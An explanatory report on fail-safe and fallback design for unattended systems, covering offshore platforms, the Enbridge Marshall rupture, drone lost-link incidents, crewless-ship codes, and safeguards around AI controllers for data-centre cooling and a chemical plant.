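The *Normally Unattended Facilities white paper* (2021) from IOGP, an association of oil and gas producers, defines these facilities as automated or remotely operated, with no personnel typically present. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), a study by the consultancy Ramboll for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, counted more than 1,000 unmanned platforms in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico and found that 148 of the 590 platforms in British waters were unmanned. Visits range from once every week or two to once in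 two years.

### Valves that close without power

A platform's ordinary control system adjusts valves to keep flow and pressure where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves, acts only when a reading crosses a limit, and then takes the process to a safe state. Engineers traditionally keep it separate from the control system so that a fault that upsets the process does not also disable the protection.

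The simplest platforms often don't fully separate control from protection. Ramboll found that the most complex unmanned type has separate systems for well control, emergency shutdown, fire and gas detection, and supervision, while simpler types run all four on one computer. Having less equipment reduces maintenance visits, but a single computer fault can then affect both control and protection. Such a fault is tolerable if the computer stops and the valves close as a result, but it is worse if the computer keeps running and wrongly holds them open.

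Total's *MCP-01 Operating Manual* (2003) describes how one North Sea platform was protected. MCP-01 stood about 175 km off Scotland and fed gas from several fields into pipelines to a terminal at St Fergus. Staff at the terminal ran it remotely, and a crew visited about 48 times a year. Hydraulic pressure held the emergency valves open against springs. If the pressure failed for any reason, the springs closed the valves without electricity or a message from shore. Part of the fire detection used air-filled tubing that ran through the gas-handling area, with bulbs that broke at 68°C. A broken bulb let the air out, and the loss of pressure triggered a shutdown.

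The platform had four levels of shutdown:

| Level | Typical trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unit shutdown | Pressure or temperature out of range | Isolates the gas-handling equipment; staff ashore can reset it |
| Level 2 | Gas near the equipment, or low pressure in the air supply to the instruments | Closes the import and export valves; staff ashore can then vent the gas |
| Level 1 | Fire near the equipment, or total failure of the remote-control link | Does the same, vents the gas automatically and cuts all power except one battery supply |
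| Level 0 | Gas in the control area, or a button at an evacuation point | Does the same and cuts the last battery supply |

The response also depended on whether anyone was aboard. Gas in the platform's central shaft caused a Level 1 shutdown if people were present but only Level 2 if the platform was empty. In most of the protected rooms, the system could automatically release carbon dioxide to put out a fire only when nobody was aboard, because the gas suffocates people.

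### Time limits after a lost link

MCP-01 had two communication routes to shore. If remote control failed completely, the platform went to Level 1 automatically. The remaining battery supply kept monitoring and communications running for up to three hours, then switched off with about an hour of charge left for restarting the safety system. The valves needed no power to stay closed, so the platform stayed isolated after people ashore could no longer monitor it. The batteries for its navigation lights lasted 96 hours, after which the unlit platform would have been a hazard to ships.

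US regulations allow more time in some cases. *What are the maximum allowable valve closure times and hydraulic bleeding requirements*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), covers seabed wells that a platform controls through electrical and hydraulic lines. If the electrical signal fails, the platform can often close the valves by releasing the hydraulic pressure that holds them open. An operator who can do this within the closing times listed in the rule may keep producing and has 12 hours to notify the regulator.

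An operator who cannot meet those times must notify the regulator immediately. The operator must also start shutting in the wells by bleeding one of two hydraulic systems within 120 minutes, and bleed the other within 180 minutes. The regulator can approve a different schedule to prevent hydrates, ice-like solids that can block a pipe when gas and water cool after a hurried shutdown.

The limit is much shorter when a vessel is working above the wells and might drop something on them. If production continues during such work, eCFR's *Emergency action and safety system shutdown* requires the vessel and the platform to stay in constant contact. If they lose contact for 20 minutes, the platform must shut in every well at risk. The link is a safeguard because the vessel's crew would use it to tell the platform to close the wells.

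Some of the valve timers allow a person to delay a shutdown, but only up to a limit. For example, one underwater valve must close within five minutes of an emergency shutdown on the platform, but a person may reset a five-minute timer to hold it open for up to 20 minutes in total. Under the same table, the valve where the pipeline comes aboard must close within 45 seconds, with no provision for delay.

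### Voting among sensors

A single faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown or miss a real leak, so designers install several and base the shutdown decision on how many detect danger. Suppose that each sensor has a 0.02 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm over some period, and that sensors fail independently.

Suppose each of two sensors independently misses a danger with probability 0.02 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05. If either sensor can trigger a shutdown, the system misses a danger only when both do, with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, but a false alarm from either one stops the plant, with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If both sensors must agree, the probability of a false shutdown falls to 0.05² = 0.0025, but the probability of missing a danger rises to 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, almost twice that of a single sensor.

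With three sensors and a requirement that any two agree, the system misses a danger if at least two sensors miss it:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a false-trip probability of about 0.0073. Two-of-three voting therefore performs better than a single sensor on both measures, but it requires maintaining two more sensors.

These figures are too optimistic if one cause can disable several sensors together. A technician might calibrate all three wrongly, or ice might cover them all. As an illustration, suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects every sensor at once:

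| Votes needed | Missed danger, independent | Missed danger, 10% shared | False trip, independent | False trip, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.0004 | 0.0023 | 0.0975 | 0.0925 |
| Two of two | 0.0396 | 0.0376 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 |
| Two of three | 0.0012 | 0.0030 | 0.0073 | 0.0109 |

With one-of-two voting, the shared failure, which has a probability of 0.002, makes a missed danger almost six times as likely. Adding sensors of the same kind cannot reduce the probability of a missed danger below 0.002, but adding a different kind of sensor in a different place might.

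Taum Sauk's owners got both parts wrong. The main gauges hung in the same loose pipe, so their errors had a shared cause. The owners also changed the backup probes from one-of-two to two-of-two voting, which, on the figures above, makes a missed danger about a hundred times as likely.

On MCP-01, the number of detectors needed to trigger a shutdown depended on the hazard. For gas, two of three detectors usually had to report 60% of the lowest concentration that can burn, though a single detector could raise an alarm. Around the main gas-handling equipment, one of three flame detectors was enough. The three gas detectors in each group were connected to separate input modules, so the failure of one module could not disable the whole group.

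### Why false trips are dangerous as well as expensive

Suppose the probabilities above apply to one year, and a platform has 20 independent groups of sensors. One-of-two voting would then cause about two false trips a year, compared with one every seven years for two-of-three. On many platforms, each false trip could require an extra visit by air or sea, although engineers designed the site to keep people away. Ramboll reports that on most of the platform types it studied, a shutdown that starts on the platform may need an on-site reset. MCP-01's crew had to be aboard to reset an emergency shutdown or refill the pipework with gas.

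Refilling requires care. On MCP-01, the crew opened the import valve slightly and let the pressure equalise before opening it fully. They then filled the next section through a small bypass, and opened the export valve only when the pressure was equal on both sides. Total also told staff not to reopen an emergency valve until they knew why it had closed.

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats restarting as a hazard in its own right. Its guide for offshore inspectors, *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, lists returning plant to service after maintenance or an idle period among twelve core areas for preventing leaks. This listing doesn't show how often restarts lead to accidents.

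A high-level shutdown can also cut power to equipment that people need in an emergency. Step Change in Safety's *High Value Learning* describes an offshore site where maintenance on a safety instrumented system accidentally triggered the highest level of shutdown, and the resulting power cut impaired several emergency systems. *Floating production platform evacuated amid power outage*, from the marine contractors' association IMCA, describes a platform that was running on a single backup power supply when that supply failed. As the crew brought the emergency generator into service, the emergency circuits lost power and an abandon-platform sequence began. Every time the control system rebooted, its logic tripped the generator's circuit breaker again. A latched stop, like those proposed for mine trucks, needs a release that still works after the stop has cut the power.

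Operators can avoid some visits by resetting platforms remotely. Ramboll notes that on the platforms crews visit least, operators use cameras to check the site before a reset. An ordinary camera can show a fire or a bent pipe, but not a small leak of colourless gas.

Restarting is simplest when everyone agrees the alarm was false. If a pipeline pressure alarm on a US subsea well turns out to be false, the eCFR rule lets the operator resume production without contacting the regulator. This saves time, but it relies on the operator to judge correctly that the alarm was false.

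### The Marshall rupture of 2010

Enbridge staff in Edmonton, Alberta, ran Line 6B, a crude oil pipeline that crosses Michigan. At 5:58 PM on 25 July 2010, as an operator was completing a planned shutdown, the pipe split open in a wetland near Marshall. The staff then misinterpreted a long series of alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

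The nearest pumping station shut itself down and its pressure fell to zero. About three minutes after the first pressure alarms, the leak-detection software raised its alarm for the largest category of leak. The analyst on duty attributed that alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipeline is too low. But column separation usually occurs on high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The alarm then cleared, as such alarms do once the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure.

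The line stayed shut down for ten hours, as planned. Residents began reporting a strong smell to emergency services at 9:25 PM. Firefighters looked for a natural gas leak but found none, and nobody told Enbridge about the smell.

A new shift restarted the line at 4:04 AM. The leak alarm went off again at 4:12, and a second analyst also blamed column separation. The pressure beyond Marshall barely rose. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". By about 5 AM, oil was entering the line at around 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The shift lead had the line shut down at 5:03.

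Two hours later, with a supervisor's permission, they tried again and pumped for another half hour. In mid-morning the next shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager advised against it, arguing that somebody would have noticed and smelled a rupture, and was willing to let them start the line a third time. Before they did, a gas-company worker phoned at 11:17 AM to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break within minutes.

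The rupture had gone unrecognised for more than 17 hours. The NTSB put the spill at 843,444 gallons, of which 683,436 (81%) entered the broken line during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. Canada's National Energy Board later checked the Edmonton control room and likewise concluded that Enbridge had wrongly attributed the alarms to column separation.

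Frequent harmless alarms had made that explanation easy to accept. One analyst estimated that column separation accounted for three out of five calls in a typical shift. On Line 6B, however, such alarms were rare, and none of the recent ones had been near Marshall. The software used the same pressure readings as the operators' displays, so it was not an independent check. Its settings were also wrong during the first restart because nobody had adjusted them for closed valves at another station, which gave staff another reason to distrust it.

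### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation. In 1991 another of its pipelines ruptured in Minnesota and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company then adopted what staff called the ten-minute rule, which required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

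People had to carry out this timeout default, and on 26 July they exceeded the limit twice. The NTSB found that staff had become used to exceeding it, because pumping in more oil is the normal way to fix column separation.

The rule would have limited the total spill to roughly 235,000 to 295,000 gallons, provided that nobody started the line again. The two restarts lasted about 91 minutes in total, so oil entered the line at an average of 7,500 gallons a minute. Stopping ten minutes after the first restart would have limited the added oil to about 75,000 gallons, and stopping ten minutes after the first leak alarm would have limited it to about 135,000. The rule could have done little about the first 160,000 gallons, because the line was already shutting down when it broke.

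Staff wanted an exception because filling a partly drained pipeline can take longer than ten minutes, and a strict cut-off would make some legitimate starts impossible. A draft procedure let them estimate the filling time and start counting the ten minutes once that time had passed. An operator had used it successfully on a line that the company had drained on purpose. At Marshall, the shift lead applied the draft after the restart had begun and estimated that filling would take 20 minutes. That would have allowed half an hour from the start of pumping, but the line ran for an hour.

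Requiring a supervisor's approval did not help either, because the supervisor had no new information and relied on the analyst's explanation. Enbridge's approved procedure for suspected column separation also required field staff to check for a leak before anyone requested permission to restart. Nobody sent them, and the control room treated the lack of phone calls from Marshall as evidence that the pipe was intact.

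A capped timer like those in the US subsea rules would have limited the length of each run, but if it reset with every start, it would still have allowed any number of short runs. A limit on missing oil would suit a pipeline better. Staff would enter the volume they expected filling to take, and the pumps would stop automatically once the difference between oil pumped and oil received exceeded that volume. With the shift lead's estimate of 20 minutes, the pumps would have stopped after roughly 150,000 gallons.

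The controller should then latch the stop until someone has looked at the line. This would delay some harmless starts, and the wait could be long on a remote stretch of pipeline. At Marshall it would probably have been short, because Enbridge had a maintenance depot in the town and its employees were at the scene within half an hour of the gas worker's call.

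## Drones and ships that lose contact with their operators

A pipeline can stay shut until someone inspects it, but a winged drone cannot stop in mid-air, and a hovering one eventually runs out of fuel or battery power. A drone's response to losing the link to its remote operator is therefore decided before take-off.

A drone's uplink carries the pilot's commands, and its downlink sends information about the aircraft back to the ground. UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures*, a trade-press report on a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the failure of either one counts as a lost link. If only the downlink fails, the pilot can still send commands but can't monitor the aircraft, whereas losing only the uplink leaves the pilot able to monitor the aircraft but not control it.

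Pilots on board have a legal duty to see and avoid other aircraft. A drone has nobody in the cockpit to do this, which the FAA (2013) gave as one reason its rules place so much emphasis on the drone's link with its operator.

### A lost-link procedure step by step

The operator writes the plan for a lost link before the flight. According to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a reference page for pilots, the plan should contain at least a route, points where the aircraft can circle, altitudes, a communications procedure, and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. The plan has to run without help from the ground, like a spacecraft's critical sequence.

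The procedure begins with a timer, because interference and terrain often interrupt a radio link briefly. According to a document from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, link standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, require the aircraft to enter a "Lost C2 Link state" if an interruption lasts too long. C2 means command and control. Until then, the aircraft carries on as before.

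A longer timer causes fewer false alarms but delays the drone's response to a real loss of contact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flight has 20 harmless interruptions whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of five seconds. The expected number that outlast a timer of *T* seconds, and so cause false alarms, is 20 × e^(−*T*/5).

| Timer | Needless lost-link procedures | Distance flown before the procedure starts |
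|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.7 per flight | 0.5 km |
| 30 seconds | One in 20 flights | 1.5 km |
| 60 seconds | One in about 8,000 flights | 3.1 km |

Based on these figures, 30 seconds seems reasonable over open country but much too long near an airport. Real links probably have more long interruptions than this curve implies, since a hill can block a signal for minutes.

When the timer runs out, the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radar with a four-digit code, switches to 7400 to alert air traffic control to the lost link. Older systems may still send 7600, the code for a failed radio. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* points out that 7600 would imply that a pilot can still see and control the aircraft. *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), from CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, reports that ICAO's drone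 panel had agreed on 7400. Having a separate code for a lost link also lets the aircraft switch to a different code if something else goes wrong, such as an engine failure.

An aircraft that loses its link flies a preset route, often to a point where it can circle. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) tells controllers who see 7400, the transponder code for a lost link, to look up the procedure in the aircraft's certificate or authorisation and to coordinate with others as necessary so the aircraft can follow it. The FAA added this to its standing orders for controllers in 2017.

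Circling gives the ground crew time to try to reconnect, perhaps through another antenna or control station. If they fail, the aircraft lands at the chosen airfield or, if it cannot reach any airfield, ends its flight at one of the places the operator picked beforehand.

The rules are still developing. ICAO adopted its first standards for drone control links in March 2021. The standards body RTCA has published DO-400, a set of lost-link procedures comparable to those for a crewed aircraft whose radio fails. The FAA would have to consider DO-400 formally before it became official guidance, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. Ryan's (2026) *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the FAA's Part 108, a broader rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, was still under federal review on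 3 December 2026.

### Why a predictable response can be better than a clever one

Nobody can redirect a drone that has lost its link, so everyone else has to keep out of its way. They need much less room if they know where it is going.

Suppose air traffic controllers want to keep other aircraft at least 9 km from a drone flying at 185 km/h, and are planning ten minutes ahead. The drone will cover about 31 km in that time. If they know it will fly straight along a certain route, they have to clear about 800 square kilometres. If it might turn in any direction, they have to clear a circle with a radius of 40 km, or about 5,000 square kilometres. Over 20 minutes, the areas are about 1,400 and 16,000 square kilometres, because the corridor only gets longer while the circle expands in every direction.

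A drone that has lost contact with its operator may find an airfield closer than the one in its flight plan. Diverting there would shorten the flight, and a pilot on board might well do it. But air traffic controllers have been moving other aircraft off the planned route, and may have sent some of them towards the closer airfield. The drone's software can't take this into account because it has no information about what the controllers have done. An improvised response that would be best in empty sky can therefore be a bad one in traffic.

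The objection to a rigid plan is that conditions change after take-off. A route that was clear in the morning may lead through a thunderstorm by the afternoon. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA study, calls for procedures that are flexible enough for a variety of situations, are not over-prescriptive, and allow a safe landing even if the weather changes unexpectedly. It also calls for measuring the burden on controllers and nearby traffic.

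Operators can get some of that flexibility by writing alternatives into the plan, such as a second airfield to use if the wind at the first exceeds a stated limit. The aircraft still chooses in flight, but air traffic controllers know the options. Each alternative gives them more to look up, so the plan can't include many.

A lost-link plan is of little use to controllers if they can't find it quickly. FAA researchers noted that the paper authorisations drones flew under were not designed to get lost-link information to controllers effectively, and tested putting the lost-link routes into published flight procedures instead. According to the NASA study, the standard arrival routes in those procedures often don't connect directly to a runway approach. Controllers normally direct pilots between the two by radio, so a lost-link plan has to specify that part of the route.

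### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. A Navy commander quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the helicopter should have returned to the airfield immediately and landed. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that it was about 40 miles from Washington and that the FAA had been notified.

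The crew restored the link by moving to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter back. It landed undamaged, according to sUAS News' *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma* (2010).

FlightGlobal reported that the Navy restricted Fire Scout operations and blamed a "software anomaly" for letting the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) cites reports that a user's action also contributed. "Software anomaly" could mean that the aircraft failed to notice the lost link, failed to select the return plan or failed to follow it.

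The helicopter lost its link and did not start the return it was expected to make. A fault in software that runs only after a lost link can stay hidden through many ordinary flights, so operators need to test the response by deliberately cutting the link in a large area of empty airspace. The attempt to reconnect worked only because the helicopter could still receive and obey commands. Otherwise, stopping the flight would have required something independent of the faulty software, such as a separate device that ends the flight at a boundary.

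### The Predator B that had no engine power

A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 while US Customs and Border Protection was using it to patrol the Mexican border at night. The drone had entered its lost-link procedure before it crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the crash to a mistake made in the ground control station.

The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. When the pilot's console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the camera operator's. A lever there that had been adjusting the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel valve, and its position cut off the fuel. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer, but the pilot did not use it.

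The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not work out why, so the pilot shut down the ground equipment to break the link and trigger the drone's lost-link procedure. The drone began to follow its preset route while gliding downwards with no engine. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, so the crew could not reconnect, and it hit the ground without hurting anyone.

The lost-link plan was designed for an aircraft that had lost only its link and could still hold its altitude. Pilots can easily come to treat such a procedure as a general safe mode because it is familiar and takes over from them. At Nogales it could not restart the fuel supply, and breaking the link meant that the pilot could no longer correct the lever from the ground. A better plan would have had the aircraft check engine power first and, if there was none, head for a preselected crash site within gliding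 distance.

With the engine off, the aircraft ran on its battery and saved power by switching off equipment, including the transponder. This also made the flight harder for others to follow, and the aircraft could no longer send controllers a code for lost link or engine failure. The transponder should be among the last things a drone in trouble switches off.

### Four ways for a crewless ship to wait

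A ship floats without power, so it has more options than an aircraft. It can drift, anchor, use its engines to hold position, or proceed slowly, but each option depends on the surrounding water and on which of the ship's systems still work.

| Fallback | What has to work | Where it may be safe | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Little beyond a sound hull, lights and signals | Open sea with few ships | Near rocks, or in a narrow channel |
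| Anchor | Anchor gear, in shallow enough water with a seabed that holds | Sheltered coastal waters | Shipping lanes, or above cables and pipelines |
| Hold position | Engines, steering and a reliable position reading | Open water outside a port | A busy channel, or a storm too strong for the engines |
| Proceed slowly | Engines, steering and sensors that detect other ships | A wide, familiar route | Fog with faulty sensors, or a current that overpowers the steering |

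Whether a ship can safely drift can change quickly during a voyage. A ship 12 nautical miles from a reef, drifting towards it at two knots, has six hours before it hits. If a tug can arrive in four, the ship is in a safe state. In a channel with half a nautical mile of clearance, a ship drifting at the same speed has 15 minutes. Baidu's cars stopped in their lanes after a suspected network fault, but a single default like that would be wrong for part of almost any ship's route.

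### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code is built around an "operational envelope", a description of what the ship can do and the conditions in which it can do so safely. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

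If one system fails but the ship can still operate within its operating envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state". If it cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a "fallback state" that the designers defined in advance. If it leaves the envelope without reaching a fallback state, it may be in an "unsafe state", and a deviation beyond the fallback state should activate a contingency plan. One passage on fault tolerance uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which blurs the distinction between degraded and fallback states.

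Designers must specify how the ship enters each fallback state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and they must be able to test each of these steps. The fallback must not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. Its safety record should list the conditions for entering each fallback, any order of priority, and any differences between phases of the voyage. For example, a ship might drift in mid-ocean but anchor near a port.

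The Code doesn't prescribe which fallback suits which waters, though it says anchoring equipment should be operable remotely or autonomously during a fallback. Leaving the choice of fallback open is sensible for a goal-based code covering many kinds of ship, but it means that designers and the national authorities that approve their plans must make the hardest judgement.

The connection to shore should survive any single failure. If it is lost or deteriorates, the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary", so a ship that can navigate safely by itself may be able to continue. The rule is stricter after a security incident, when a ship that loses communication should enter an appropriate fallback state and be able to stay there until it regains a secure link and control. A working link is not enough to end the fallback state, because an attacker might control the remote centre.

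Losing contact also conflicts with the Code's principle that the crew or remote operators should always be able to take over. If nobody is aboard, the remote operators can't take over until the link returns.

Other ships need to know what a crewless ship will do, just as pilots and controllers do with a drone. The Code requires autonomous ships to follow the international collision regulations and gives them no privilege over conventional ships. Those regulations include a signal, two red lights at night, for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required because of exceptional circumstances. A ship that has lost its link but can still steer might not qualify. The Code's provision on announcing a fallback state mentions the crew and remote operators but not nearby ships, so it provides no equivalent of the drones' code 7400. A standard signal for "no operator in contact, following a preset plan"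 would fill that gap if other ships could also find out the plan.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the safety committee is due to restart its working group in December 2026 to design a phase for gathering experience. The committee expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. If governments use the experience-gathering phase to record each fallback along with the ship's location, the weather and the time until help arrived, the mandatory version could give more specific advice on when to drift and when to anchor.

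## AI control of data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

A drone or ship that loses its operator depends on a plan written before departure. A cooling plant usually has a better fallback in the older controller that ran it before the AI. Google and the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials both relied on a return to conventional control when they let AI operate real equipment. Both sites had staff, so they show how well such a handover works with people present but give only indirect evidence about an empty site.

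### Google's cooling controller

Google's first AI cooling system only made recommendations, which data-centre operators had to carry out by hand. The operators told the developers that this took too much effort. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, whose title includes the company's own savings figure. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper, notes that later researchers criticised the figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

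In 2018 Google let the AI change the cooling settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. A model in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination predicted to use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the choice against its own constraints before applying it.

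Google listed eight safeguards. Gamble and Gao describe most of them only briefly, but in enough detail to work out roughly what each would catch:

| Safeguard | Anomaly it should catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping low-confidence actions | Conditions unlike the training data, such as record heat | A confident mistake |
| Checking actions in the cloud and again on site | A setting outside the permitted range | A harmful setting inside both sets of limits |
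| Continuous monitoring | A permitted setting with an unexpected effect, such as overheating | A problem that no sensor measures |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A breach of the safety constraints | A breach that monitoring misses |
| Smooth transfer | A sudden jump in settings during the failover | A fault that needs an abrupt response |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A broken link or a stalled cloud model | Bad data sent over a working link |
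| Ordinary rules as a backup | A faulty AI, once it is off | Broken cooling equipment |
| Human override | Anything an operator notices | Anything nobody notices |

None of the eight safeguards would reliably catch a faulty sensor that every layer depends on, the same weakness as at Taum Sauk. If a temperature sensor reads low, the cloud model, both checks, the monitoring and the backup rules may all treat warm water as cool.

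Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings. This probably makes the handover easier too, because the plant is fairly close to its usual condition when the older rules take over.

Google reported that efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. This comparison can't separate the AI's contribution from other changes at the sites.

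### Alternating the AI and the older controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that made a fairer comparison. It tested a similar controller at a university and at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions earn the most numerical reward, given here for using less energy.

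The AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The developers, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, reported energy savings of 9% and 13%. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, so the AI was compared with a well-maintained system. Its savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was close to full capacity and there was little left to optimise.

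The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on the results, such as water temperature. Software can guarantee the first kind by never proposing a forbidden setting. It can only predict whether a setting will satisfy the second kind, so the developers trained ten neural networks and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit *u*, a setting stayed in the running only if

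*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions and *σ* is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. The setting passes if *σ* is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.8.

This filter works only if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. In early versions of the model, the proposed settings had little effect on the predictions, because the older controller had rarely varied them and so the training data contained few examples of other settings. Ten networks trained on the same data could easily share that mistake and produce similar predictions. The developers found the problem by checking predictions against known facts about the equipment, for instance that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy.

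The older controller was in charge by default, and the building accepted the AI's settings only after a Trane operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the older controller automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no acceptable setting. Trane and the developers could also switch the AI off by hand, but only Trane could then switch it back on. This works like the latched stop proposed for mine trucks, except that the plant keeps running.

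Some of the handbacks were effectively false trips. Facility managers had never had to write down their constraints so precisely, and some combinations ruled out every setting. The older controller also took actions that the AI's constraints prohibited. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the limits. Loosening protection to stop false trips contributed to the flood at Taum Sauk, but here the older controller's record was some evidence that the stricter limits were unnecessary.

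The daily alternation also tested the fallback, because each building returned to its older controller roughly 45 times over three months. A company that runs its AI continuously gets much less practice at switching back.

### What runs today

It is hard to tell how much direct control AI now has over cooling at Google's data centres. Google's current page on data-centre sustainability, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports efficiency figures for 2025 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling. The summary of Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, recorded a couple of weeks after a blackout across Chile, lists AI for optimising cooling plants among the topics. Pellerzi, a Google engineer, describes the sites as only partly automated, with people still doing repairs.

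It is also unclear what kind of AI the 2018 system was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the commercial-building trial as reinforcement learning but not Google's data centres, because no public primary source establishes that they used it.

Elsewhere, operators increasingly use AI for cooling, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), which warns that the advertised savings are not always comparable. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being in its early stages. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends introducing the AI in "shadow mode", where it reads live data but its decisions are only logged and compared with the existing controller's. This can expose strange decisions without risk, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them.

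### The ENEOS distillation column

The clearest case of long-term use is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional automation could not do this, partly because rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature.

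The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), before letting it control the valves, engineers checked its decisions against live data and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense.

Operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global's report on a 2026 conference talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. If engineers couldn't explain the model's behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear, they returned the model to training.

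The AI then ran the column by itself for 35 days from 17 January 2022. After a maintenance shutdown it continued for almost a year, and the plant formally adopted it in March 2023. By the time of the talk it had been in use for more than four years, with no problems attributed to the model. The companies report that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Nearly all the evidence comes from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage.

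One claim about the model's robustness is uncertain. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the model did not stay in use unchanged.

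The plant has several safeguards in case the AI's behaviour or inputs look wrong. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do. The plant's existing alarms, its interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its separate safety equipment all remain active. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional operation, and the companies planned in advance how to respond to an AI malfunction. Their public accounts don't describe an automatic return to conventional control like the one in the commercial-building trial, so if a problem stays within the fixed limits, the response may depend largely on an operator noticing it.

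Conventional operation of these two valves meant a person adjusting them by hand, so the fallback is weaker at an unattended site. With nobody there, the control system could perhaps hold the valves where they were and let the interlocks stop the process if the level drifted too far, but it couldn't adjust the valves as the operators had.

Operators also hesitated to use their authority. A plant employee told Yokogawa that during the 35 days operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually in that period. The column changes slowly enough to leave time for a phone call, but on a faster process the same hesitation could be dangerous.

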